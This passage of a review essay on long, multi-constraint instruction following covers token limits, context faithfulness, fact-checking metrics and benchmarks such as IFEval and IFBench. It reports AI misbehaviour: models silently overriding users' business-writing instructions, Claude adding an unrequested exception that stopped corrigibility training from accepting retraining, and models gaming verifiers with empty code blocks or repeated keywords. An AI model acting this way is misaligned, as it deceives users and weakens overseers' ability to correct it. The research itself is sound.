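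A pattern like this could serve as a warning sign if it held in many other runs, but it doesn't show that lost attention causes the failure. The loop may instead cause the drop in attention, because a model that is repeating a phrase can predict the next word without the prompt. Attention weights also add up to 1, so the average weight on each prompt token tends to shrink as the output grows, even in a successful run. A better test would be to change the attention weights directly, without changing the text, and see whether the model then stops or skips ahead.

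He et al. fairly call the traces "diagnostic, correlational evidence". Their suggestion that models stop early because the prompt no longer fits in the context is less convincing, since one of their failed outputs was only 313 tokens long.

### Blocking the early ending

Their remedy, GLoBo, changes the model's logits, the scores from which the software computes token probabilities. It works in three steps:

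1. Until the last section has begun, it blocks the end marker. It also blocks stock closing phrases such as "I hope these".
2. When a section reaches its target length, it waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph and then strongly boosts the title of the next section.
3. If no such break comes within a set margin, for example 100 tokens, it boosts the title anyway.

With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words for the 100-chapter story, about 35 times as many as without it. A model judge that ignored length gave both versions the same quality score, 86.7%. Generation was about 11% slower with GLoBo.

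The abstract reports a 148% increase in the base model's mean length and a 69% reduction in volatility, but those figures match a comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the increase in length is far larger, but volatility (LVC) falls only from 17.0% to 14.0%. Inconsistent baselines also make it hard to tell how well GLoBo works on other models. Llama 3.1 8B's baseline MLA on the 100-section task is 1.7% in the main results but 48.3% in the test of GLoBo on other models.

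Even with GLoBo, the outputs averaged 88 sections instead of 100. GLoBo blocked the end marker until the last section, so something else, such as a token limit, probably ended some runs early. Like a mask that enforces an exact count, the method would also keep a model writing after it had used every fact in the description.

### Early endings and token limits

A list can also be short because the software stops the output at a token limit. If the limit is 4,096 tokens and each fact takes 25, a list of 200 facts ends partway through item 164, even if the model has made no mistakes.

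The finish reason distinguishes this problem from an early ending by the model itself, which a higher limit wouldn't fix.

In LongProc, ordinary models usually stopped early even when they had tokens to spare, while reasoning models sometimes used up their 16,000 tokens before giving a final answer. In LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or close to a model's maximum if that was lower. Among the models that fell short, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models were held back by their output limits, and the others stopped far below theirs.

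Reasoning makes the output limit harder to judge because it may count towards the same total. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each had a limit of 24,000 tokens, which for Claude covered both the reasoning and the reply. If a model used 20,000 tokens on reasoning, the remaining 4,000 would fit only 160 of the 200 facts.

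Token limits also affect which results researchers can compare. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, leaves out LIFEBench's targets of 4,000 words or more because its base models can't write that much in one output. Developers often publish scores without stating the token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the settings reported for SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Zhipu reported a limit of 32,000 output tokens for GLM-5.1, but the list gives no limit for several Anthropic and OpenAI models.

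## Staying consistent with the supplied context

A list of exactly twenty well-formed items can still get the ferry accident wrong in any of four ways. The instruction not to contradict the description rules out only the first of these directly.

| Failure | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the description | "Ansel Line replaced the buoy in 2021." | The description gives 2020. |
| Adding something unsupported | "Ansel Line paid every passenger compensation." | The description doesn't mention compensation. |
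| Contradicting an earlier item | "No passenger received any money from Ansel Line." | It clashes with the compensation item, but not with the description. |
| Leaving out something required | No item gives the cause of the accident. | The user had asked for the cause. |

Entailment is the usual way to separate the first two failures. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true given the text, contradicts it if the statement must be false, and is neutral on it otherwise. The description entails a replacement in 2020, contradicts one in 2021, and is neutral on compensation.

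Neutral items can do as much harm as contradictions. In the synthetic document pipeline, an invented payment would get its own set of documents, and the trained model would learn something the researcher never chose.

### When the context contradicts what the model knows

A model can base what it writes on the prompt or on what it learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two conflict. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting claim. The models only had to summarise the documents. A model judge counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

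The main measure, FaithGap, is the difference between the two faithfulness rates:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{accepted claims}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{conflicting claims})$$

All the models had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the prompt asked only for a summary. The table shows two of the models, with and without an instruction to reason first.

| Model | Prompt | Accepted claims | Conflicting claims | Gap (points) |
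|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | summarise | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | reason, then summarise | 95.0% | 54.3% | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | summarise | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | reason, then summarise | 42.4% | 10.3% | 32.1 |

Reasoning made both models less faithful. Claude's gap hardly changed, but only because its summaries of accepted claims also became much worse. Claude often described the documents as parody or thought experiments, including some whose claims were correct but counterintuitive.

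The paper describes these changes as silent, which fits some models better than others. On documents about safety-related topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim without saying so only 1.3% of the time. One version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of its summaries. Both behaviours lower the faithfulness rate, but a pipeline can detect a refusal more easily than a reversed claim, which looks like a normal summary.

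Zahraei and colleagues trace most of the effect to direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns to prefer one of two answers. Tulu 3 70B's gap rose from 4.2 points before this stage to 31.2 after it. They attribute this to training pairs that penalise faithful summaries of objectionable claims. That can't be the whole cause, because the gap still reached about 20 points in a controlled run without safety data.

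They also report that larger models have larger gaps. Llama's grew from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion, perhaps because the larger model has learned more facts and its answers are harder to change through context. But DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than either, was more faithful than Llama 70B to conflicting claims when told to reason first (71.6% against 54.3%), so size alone doesn't determine how faithful a model is.

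An invented context can be easy for a model to follow. On subjects where training had given the models no firm answer, such as open scientific questions, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time when simply asked to summarise. No model has learned anything about the *Calder Rose*, so the wrong year in the sample reply is probably a slip. Staying consistent is harder when the invented world contradicts something the model learned well in training, as the inverse cube law of gravity mentioned earlier does. A model listing twenty facts about that world could easily put the real inverse square law in one of them.

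### Following the context without accepting it

A model can also follow a false statement while representing it as false. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts inside a tag in Qwen3-8B's prompt and asked questions that depended on them. When the unmodified model went along with a fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. Its "belief rate" on simple questions was only 0.09, but that measure counts any mention of the prompt as a failure, so the model didn't necessarily contradict the prompt the other 91% of the time. In a list of facts, an item that begins "According to the description" would be consistent with the prompt but probably not what the user wanted.

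They then examined the model with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle layers into words from the vocabulary. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. For most of these measurements, the unmodified model was processing text written by another model that had been trained to accept such facts, but the results were similar when it processed only the prompt. Supplying a context apparently doesn't suppress the model's existing knowledge, which could surface in each new item.

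Training a model to accept the context may also lead it to invent support for that context. In two sample responses, the model trained on these tagged facts used them as its own knowledge but also made up authorities to back them. In a list of facts, those authorities would be unsupported additions.

### Lost details and inherited errors

The ferry description contains several dates, and the model has to attach the right one to each event. After it writes "Ansel Line replaced the buoy in", the years of the accident, the hearings and the replacement are all plausible continuations. A longer description contains more such candidates and leaves a smaller share of attention for the sentence with the correct year. This may partly explain why accuracy fell on LongProc's longer table-copying tasks.

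Sometimes the lost detail is a qualification. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on low-cost fact-checking, gives an example from a radio interview. One speaker says that airlines regard both the weather and labour problems as out of their control. The other replies, "Weather, I understand", but blames the airlines for the labour problems. A generated summary says that "experts disagree" with the airlines about both. The summary is wrong about the weather, but noticing the error requires combining sentences from both speakers.

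An error in the model's output can cause further errors. If one item wrongly dates the new buoy to 2021, the model may later write that the replacement came two years after the accident. The two items then agree with each other but contradict the description. If the model instead follows the description and writes "one year after the accident", the later item is right but contradicts the earlier one. A check for agreement between items would pass the first list and fail the second.

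The experiments on copied errors described earlier suggest that models often continue an error already in the context, and Camassa and Shiller found that earlier replies could outweigh even an explicit instruction. Neither tested a factual error in one item of a list, so it isn't clear how often a single wrong year leads to errors in other items.

### Calculating the supported share

The standard measurement has three steps. A program or a model splits the output into claims, a checker tests whether the context entails each one, and the score is the share of claims that pass. In the notation of Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, an output y has a set of claims A<sub>y</sub>, of which S(y) are supported, and its factual precision is

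$$Pr(y) = \frac{S(y)}{|A_y|}$$

Suppose a list of twenty items about the ferry splits into 22 claims because two items each contain two facts. The description entails 19 of the claims, is neutral on two and contradicts one, so 19/22 (86%) are supported and 21/22 (95%) don't contradict the description. If the model corrected the contradiction, the list would satisfy the instruction to contradict nothing but still contain two invented claims. Anyone who wants only facts from the description should therefore ask for that explicitly and measure the supported share.

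A high supported share is easy to get by writing very little. One true item would score 100%. Marinescu and colleagues therefore also report a recall measure, which rises with the number of supported claims until it reaches a chosen number K, and combine the two:

$$R_K(y) = \min\left(\frac{S(y)}{K},\ 1\right), \qquad F_1@K(y) = \frac{2\,Pr(y)\,R_K(y)}{Pr(y) + R_K(y)}$$

With K set to 20, the example has a recall of 95% and a combined score of 90%. But this recall depends only on how many claims are supported, not on which ones, so twenty true facts about the weather would score 100%. Finding missing facts requires the reverse check, which tests whether the generated list entails each required fact. If the user wanted all eleven main events in the description and the list covers nine, its coverage is 82%.

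Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives models documents of up to 32,000 tokens and tells them to answer using only the document. Three model judges first reject answers that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document fully supports the rest. A short, evasive answer therefore fails even if every sentence in it is true. The best model scored about 84% when the benchmark launched in December 2024, but that result is too old to indicate how current models would do.

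### When the context disagrees with itself

These measurements assume that the context is consistent, which is less likely when it comes from several documents. FactReasoner represents each claim and passage as a true-or-false variable. A language model estimates how strongly each passage entails or contradicts each claim, and sometimes how the passages relate to each other. The system then uses all these relationships to calculate the probability that each claim is true.

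In one example, one passage entails a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9, so the claim is rated probably false (0.32). Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the claim's probability to 0.59, which counts as supported, although the third passage is neutral on the claim itself. The method would help little with the ferry description, which is a single consistent text.

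The paper also proposes an overall measure, the average of −P log P across the claims, where P is the probability that a claim is true. Unlike the share of supported claims, this measure can't distinguish a completely false response from a completely true one, because −P log P approaches zero as P approaches either zero or one. The paper mistakenly says that scores near zero indicate a truthful response and that a response whose claims are all certainly false would score infinity.

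### How far to trust the checker

*MiniCheck*'s main contribution is a small checker with 770 million parameters, trained partly on examples that require combining information from different sentences. For each of these examples, GPT-4 wrote a pair of sentences that support a fact only when read together, then a document containing both. Leaving out one of the two sentences produced a second document that no longer supported the fact. Checking the claim "Ansel Line replaced the buoy a year after the accident" requires this kind of combination if one sentence dates the accident and another dates the replacement.

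The paper reports tests of checkers on about 13,000 human-labeled claims from ten datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, was 74.7% for the small model and 75.3% for GPT-4, but the whole test cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. Cost matters because the number of checks grows quickly. According to the paper, a short biography in the FActScore study contained 26 to 41 facts, and each had to be compared with five documents, for a total of 130 to 205 checks.

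An accuracy of 75% is too low for filtering a list. Suppose that one of twenty items is unsupported and the checker is right 75% of the time on both supported and unsupported items. On average, it would flag 4.75 supported items and 0.75 unsupported ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct. With an accuracy of 99%, more than four flags in five would be correct. Current models are probably much better checkers than GPT-4 was, but when most items are supported, even a low false-alarm rate can account for many of the flags.

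These checkers also return only "supported" or "unsupported". *MiniCheck* groups contradictions with neutral claims, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, because contradictions were rare in its data. Two labels are enough when a user wants every fact to come from the description, but they can't show whether a model followed an instruction that forbids only contradictions.

Splitting sentences into separate facts before checking them did not clearly help. The paper compared checking each sentence whole with splitting it into two to four facts and requiring all of them to pass. Of eight checkers, five improved by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points and three got worse by 1.4 to 3.3. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points at roughly twice the cost. A likely reason is that single facts are easier to check, but each additional fact is another chance to wrongly reject the sentence. If a checker wrongly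 rejects 5% of true facts and its errors are independent, it will reject about 14% of true sentences that split into three facts.

This result applies to judging a sentence as a whole. Splitting a sentence still shows which part is wrong, as the paper acknowledges, and it is necessary when the score is calculated as a share of claims. If a ferry list follows the one-fact rule, its items don't need splitting.

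Replacing pronouns and other unclear references before the check didn't help either. Gunjal and Durrett found that added context improved checking, but their claims were about people who shared a name with someone else. In *MiniCheck*'s data, the checker already had a relevant document and could usually infer who "he" was. A list about one ferry is more like *MiniCheck*'s data.

### Comparing the items with each other

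Testing each item against the description takes n checks for n items. Testing every pair of items takes many more. Each item has n − 1 possible partners, which gives n(n − 1) pairings, but this counts every pair twice, so the number of checks is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A list of twenty items has 190 pairs to check for contradictions, and a list of 200 has 19,900. More pairs also mean more false alarms. If a checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of pairs, independently of the other pairs, 85% of twenty-item lists with no contradictions will have at least one false alarm.

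Most of these checks are unnecessary when the description is consistent. The items it entails are all true in the world it describes, so they can't contradict one another. A neutral item can't contradict an entailed one either, because it would then contradict the description. Once you remove the items that contradict the description, only neutral items can contradict each other, so three neutral items need only three comparisons.

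Checking pairs also misses some contradictions. Consider these items:

- The ferry was carrying 212 passengers.
- The lifeboat took all the passengers off in four trips.
- The lifeboat never carried more than 50 passengers at once.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all of them, because four trips of 50 passengers make only 200. A model judge that reads the whole list could catch this in one call. Comparing each item with the description is more dependable if the description gives the number of trips.

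### Changing a request without saying so

A model can also depart from the request itself. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured how often 15 models did this in ordinary business writing. The 145 prompts were clear, lawful tasks such as drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a personnel policy or updating an internal programming interface. A model met the standard if it wrote what the user requested or clearly separated any suggested changes from the draft. AlShikh counted a response as a silent override if it weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

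| Model or group | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than Claude, combined | 5.8% |

The percentages for the Claude models include prompts with no usable response. Excluding those prompts raises the rates to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable, which implies that about 11 and 25 responses were missing, respectively. The difference between the Claude models and the others was largest in the "Deep HR" category, at 66.7% against 5.1%. For legal tasks, where the other models also overrode instructions fairly often, the rates were 70.8% for the Claude models and 19.9% for the others.

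AlShikh is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Writer, which offers its own language models to businesses and so competes with the developers of the models in the study. This doesn't make the results wrong, but deciding what counts as an override involves judgement. If a user asks for strict payment terms and the model includes a customary exception, readers may disagree about whether it weakened the instruction or drafted the terms competently. The study's extremely small p-values make chance an implausible explanation for the difference between models, but they don't address bias in the choice of prompts or in the judging.

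Unlike inability, an override depends on what the request is about. A model that loses count at nineteen should do so whether the facts concern ferries or vaccines. The best test is to change the content and keep the task the same, as Zahraei and colleagues did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the documents with accepted claims, so its failures on the others need an explanation other than inability to summarise. The variation between business areas in AlShikh's study is weaker evidence of overrides, because legal drafting may also be harder than other tasks.

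AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of its overrides over four turns. Claude explicitly admitted substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence of what caused the overrides, since a model may agree with an accusation or invent a reason when pressed.

*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026), a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude Opus 5.5 overriding an instruction in a synthetic document pipeline. The training documents were meant to make a model believe it was strongly corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and retraining by its developers. Lundqvist asked Claude to make this believable "even in extreme cases", but Claude's prompts for the documents included an exception that let a model decline to carry out changes it finds abhorrent.

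The model never consented to objectionable retraining, no matter how many documents it was trained on, although the same technique worked for other unintuitive beliefs. When pressed, Claude said it had added the exception itself and that its notes contained no reason for it. Lundqvist calls the evidence "highly anecdotal", and no run left out the exception, so it isn't certain that the exception caused the failure. Checking the finished documents against the prompts wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the exception was already in the prompts.

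## How evaluation suites score these failures

An evaluation suite turns thousands of replies into a few numbers for comparing models. To build one, researchers choose prompts, write a verifier or a judging prompt for each constraint, and decide how to combine the results. Each of these choices can change the same model's score.

### IFEval and its four scores

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the suite that most later ones build on. IFEval uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, including word counts, required and forbidden keywords, an exact number of bullet points, JSON output and a ban on commas.

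They wrote 541 prompts in four steps:

1. They attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task.
2. A language model filtered out illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words.
3. A language model rephrased each prompt, so that a model couldn't score well just by recognising a standard wording.
4. People checked and edited every prompt.

IFEval reports four scores because it has two ways to check a constraint and two ways to combine the results. The strict check uses the reply exactly as written. The loose check also tries versions without the first line (to skip "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, the asterisks used for bold text, or any combination of these. A constraint passes the loose check if any of the eight versions, including the original, satisfies it. For each check, IFEval reports the share of constraints met and the share of prompts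 with every constraint met. These are the per-constraint pass rate and the all-pass rate, though IFEval uses other names for them.

Suppose a prompt asks for facts about the ferry accident with exactly three bullet points, no commas, and "End of list." as the final words. Here is an invented reply:

```
Sure, here are the facts:
* The Calder Rose ran aground in 2019.
* The ferry was carrying 212 passengers.
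* Nobody died in the accident.
**End of list.**
```

| Constraint | Strict | Loose | Edit that rescues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three bullet points | pass | pass | none needed |
| No commas | fail | pass | remove the first line |
| Ends with "End of list." | fail | pass | remove the asterisks |
| **Constraints met** | **33%** | **100%** | |
| **Prompts with all constraints met** | **0%** | **100%** | |

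The loose scores are perfect even though none of the eight versions meets all three constraints. Removing the asterisks fixes the ending but also deletes the bullets. The reply passes because the loose check tests each constraint separately and can use a different version for each.

The loose check is particularly unsuitable for exact counts. If a prompt asks for 20 bullet points and the model writes 22, removing the first and last lines leaves 20, so the reply passes. Zhou and colleagues warn about the same problem with word counts and recommend using the loose scores only to complement the strict ones.

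A model's result depends on which of the four IFEval scores is reported. In the original tests, GPT-4's scores ranged from 76.9% (strict, by prompt) to 85.4% (loose, by constraint), and those of the weaker PaLM 2 S ranged from 43.1% to 59.1%. An "IFEval score" is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher specifies which one it is.

### Do the scores carry over to new constraints?

IFEval's 25 constraint types are public, so developers can train on them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) cite the Nemotron-4 340B technical report, which describes generating training data from IFEval's constraints. To test whether models can also follow unfamiliar constraints, they built IFBench, which has 58 new types. Each of its 300 prompts combines a real user request with one or two constraints, such as writing every nth word in French, keeping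 a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, or producing a CSV table with seven rows.

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores on IFEval and on their own benchmark is weak evidence for this by itself, because they deliberately chose challenging constraints. Writing ten palindromes, for example, is harder than avoiding commas, so a model could score lower on their benchmark without having overfit to IFEval.

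The training experiments in "Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" are better evidence of overfitting to IFEval. When between 5 and 25 of IFEval's constraint types were added to a model's training data, the full set gave the best IFEval scores, but the number of types had less effect on IFBench scores. Other models were trained on IFEval's constraint types with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range of numbers as the test. What a model learns from a constraint is therefore partly specific to its type and numbers. A model that has practised writing exactly five bullet points may be less reliable when asked for exactly twenty facts. But these experiments used small open models, so they don't show how much of a frontier model's IFEval score comes from overfitting.

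### What near-saturation means

IFBench scores have since risen a lot. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9%. None of these is among the strongest models overall, so the newest flagships either score lower or haven't been tested.

The difference between first and second place is about one prompt in 300. With that many prompts, a score near 83% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way from random variation alone. The number of prompts also varies slightly between versions, and Zhang and colleagues report 294. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may be real generalisation, but IFBench's constraints and verifiers are now public, so developers can train on them as they did on IFEval's.

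Few recent IFEval scores seem to be available for frontier models, perhaps because the test no longer separates them. Mao and Chen describe it as near saturation, with even some models under 10 billion parameters scoring above 80%. But IFHierBench reuses IFEval's tasks and nests many of its constraints, and the best model's all-pass rate there was only slightly above 50%.

A high IFEval score therefore means that a model can usually follow a few familiar constraints on a whole reply. The ferry list requires much more. A model that passed each of its checks 95% of the time, which would be an excellent result on IFEval, would still produce few error-free lists.

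Even a perfect score would not establish that a model is reliable enough. The ferry list allows a failure rate of only about 0.2% per check if 90% of lists are to pass. If a model passed all 541 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/541} \approx 0.55\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Anyone who needs to know whether a model fails 0.2% or 0.5% of the time needs thousands of checks, preferably on their own task.

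### When a model does the grading

Programs can't check every constraint. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes constraints on content, situation and style as well as format. It has 820 instructions and makes tasks harder by adding one constraint at a time. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes "Recommend me 5 Chinese films", then "Recommend me 5 Chinese films released before 1990", and so on up to five constraints.

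Programs check the closed-ended tasks, and GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones. The judge receives the whole sequence of instructions, which shows what each step added, and gives a yes or no for each constraint. Jiang and colleagues report the per-constraint rate as the "soft satisfaction rate" and the all-pass rate as the "hard satisfaction rate". They also report how many levels in a row a model can pass, which was about three for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

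These scores depend partly on the judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4, so its FollowBench scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Vasileva's more basic objection is that a judge may have trouble with many simultaneous constraints for the same reasons as the model it grades.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested judge models in *IF-RewardBench*. They collected 6,011 replies to 842 instructions and used programs where possible, and human annotators elsewhere, to determine which constraints each reply met. They then had 22 judge models check the constraints or rank the replies to each instruction.

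The benchmark ranked one reply above another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. If one ferry list had 19 of the required 20 items and another had all 20 but put two facts in one item, the benchmark would rank neither above the other. This rule avoids having to decide how many merged facts are as bad as a missing item.

The ranking score is Kendall's τ. If a judge orders C pairs of replies correctly and D pairs incorrectly, with no ties, then

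$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 means the judge is right as often as it is wrong. The table also shows how well the judges recognised when constraints were met and when they were violated. F1 combines the share of the judge's reports that were correct with the share of real cases it found.

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Ranking (τ) |
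|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.61 means that Gemini 3 Pro ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. New human annotators, whose answers the team compared with the agreed labels, ordered 88% correctly, so even careful people disagreed on some cases.

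The first column overstates the judges' ability. The replies met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.85, the same as Llama 3.3 70B. Finding violations is harder, and the judges differ much more at it. It is also more useful, because a pipeline needs a judge to find the few faulty items among many good ones.

Judges did better on numbers and formats than on situation and style. They did worse when instructions had more constraints, which supports Vasileva's objection, and when stronger models wrote the replies. These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are probably better, but they also have to grade better replies, whose errors may be harder to find.

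A judge's score also depends on how researchers use it. GLM-4.6 scored 0.42 when it checked each constraint separately, but only 0.27 when it compared whole replies. Taking the majority verdict of five attempts raised the 0.42 to 0.48, and further attempts added nothing. For the ferry list, this favours asking the judge about atomicity and contradiction separately, and using a program to check the count and tags.

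### Finding the answer before scoring it

Programs can also parse replies incorrectly. Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation uses no judge for its scores, but Vasileva had to correct many parsing errors in its programs.

An audit of an early version found scoring problems in about 10% of reported failures. Most came from comments that models added after their answers. A model could write an essay without the letter "j" and then add "Note: I avoided the letter 'j'", which breaks the rule. Such comments accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on banned letters, although many of the answers were correct apart from the comments.

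Vasileva therefore told models to put the answer in a tag and scored only the text inside it. This removed the main source of errors but introduced another, because some models left out the tag, and the verifiers score the whole response when it is missing. Twelve of the fifteen models used the tag in at least 90% of replies, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used it in 73%, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%.

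A model that omits a requested tag has broken an instruction, and a pipeline that looks for the tag would fail. But the missing tag doesn't show whether the model can write sentences in alphabetical order, which may be the skill the check is meant to measure. This problem largely explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by all-pass rate and eleventh by per-constraint rate. Publishing the share of replies with a usable tag, and separate scores for those replies, would make the cause clear.

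The extraction program had faults of its own:

- When a model quoted the instruction about the tag before answering, the program scored the quotation. This affected more than 7,500 checks.
- When a model wrote several JSON objects, the program combined everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. Correcting this would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on one type of logic puzzle from 15% to 59%.
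- The program split tables and lists into "sentences", which led it to reject many replies that had met constraints on sentence order.

Vasileva fixed these three problems before calculating the final scores, but a fourth remains. The program can't read some list formats, so it rejects correct answers to puzzles that ask for items in order. In a sample of near misses, about 27% of the answers marked wrong on these puzzles were correct.

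Most of these errors make models look worse than they are. A low pass rate on a new verifier is therefore a reason to read some of the failed replies, especially those that almost passed, before concluding that the model can't do the task.

### Unequal token budgets

In Vasileva's tests of fifteen models, Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 output tokens and second with a limit of 16,384. At the lower limit, it often used up its tokens on reasoning before finishing an answer.

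The published ranking uses the higher limit for Claude but 4,096 tokens for the other fourteen models, so Claude's second place isn't based on a like-for-like comparison. At least one other model would also have benefited from a higher limit. In a separate experiment with a larger budget, DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-pass rate fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

No single token limit is fair for every purpose, because a low one penalises models that reason at length and a high one hides how many extra tokens they use. Evaluators can instead report scores at several limits, along with the tokens used and the share of replies that were cut off.

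Missing replies also affect the comparison. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 340 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 4,527 prompts, and another 57 failed because of technical errors. Vasileva left all of these out but counted refusals by GPT-5.2 itself as failures, though a user would experience both kinds of refusal in the same way. If the missing Claude replies counted as failures and were spread evenly across the test, Claude's all-pass rate would fall from 49.6% to about 45%, and it would still rank second.

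### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier checks only the conditions written into its code. One constraint in Vasileva's benchmark requires a certain number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the replies that passed, models had written empty ones. The share ranged from 51% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The paper describes this verifier as requiring non-empty blocks, but the program apparently didn't enforce that. The empty blocks are somewhat understandable, since an essay on renewable energy has no natural use for code.

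Another constraint requires sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, so that the first sentence is as long as the last, the second as long as the second to last, and so on. Llama 3.1 405B met it in one case by writing three sentences, then a long middle one, and then the same three sentences in reverse order. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences for the same prompt, counting and revising as it went, but the sentences in two of its three pairs differed in length by one word. It failed, although its reply was probably closer than Llama's to what a user would want.

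The ferry request has similar loopholes. Twenty empty `<fact>` tags would pass the checks for count and format. Twenty copies of "Nobody died in the accident" would pass all four checks, since each copy is a single fact that agrees with the description.

A check can also search the wrong text. Mao and Chen give the example of a report whose "Highlights" subsection must mention "YoY" (year on year). A program that searches the whole reply would pass any report containing "YoY", even one with no "Highlights" subsection.

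After reinforcement learning on verifiers, a model can, in extreme cases, ignore the task completely. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also required several keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. None of these constraints required an answer to the question, and the model's output just repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

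*Jais 2* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic language models, describes one remedy, which is to give a reply zero if it is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets. This would catch the repeated keywords and probably the twenty copies of one ferry fact. But deciding whether a reply is coherent takes judgement, so the remedy gives up some of the objectivity that makes verifiers attractive.

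Partial credit can overstate how often a model fully meets a requirement. Vasileva's verifiers give 0.96 to a 48-word response when 50 words are required. For the ban on repeated words, partial-credit scores were 50 percentage points above the pass rate. On prompts that were deliberately impossible to satisfy in full, the gap for banned letters was about 65 points. Partial credit helps developers see whether a model is improving, but a list with 19 of 20 requested facts would score 0.95 and still be unusable in a pipeline that needs all 20.

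### Which suites cover the ferry request

LIFT-Bench is one of the suites closest to the ferry request, because it attaches constraints to particular parts of a document and checks content as well as format. Each main prompt gives a topic and an outline, and may require one section, for example, to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how a championship began. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) bases 90% of the score on the constraints for each section and 10% on following the outline, so that a model can't score well on structure alone.

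| Model | With an outline | Without an outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

These scores are weighted averages over constraints, so they don't measure how often a document meets every constraint, and a prompt can have up to 80. If a prompt had 40 constraints and a model met each one independently 96% of the time, about 20% of its documents would meet all 40.

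The scores without an outline need more caution. These prompts have far fewer constraints, but each applies to the whole reply. GPT-5 nano is by far the weakest model in the table when it has an outline, but without one it ties with GPT-5.5 and beats two other frontier models. These scores may therefore partly reflect odd prompts or judging errors. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 of 0.73 against human annotators.

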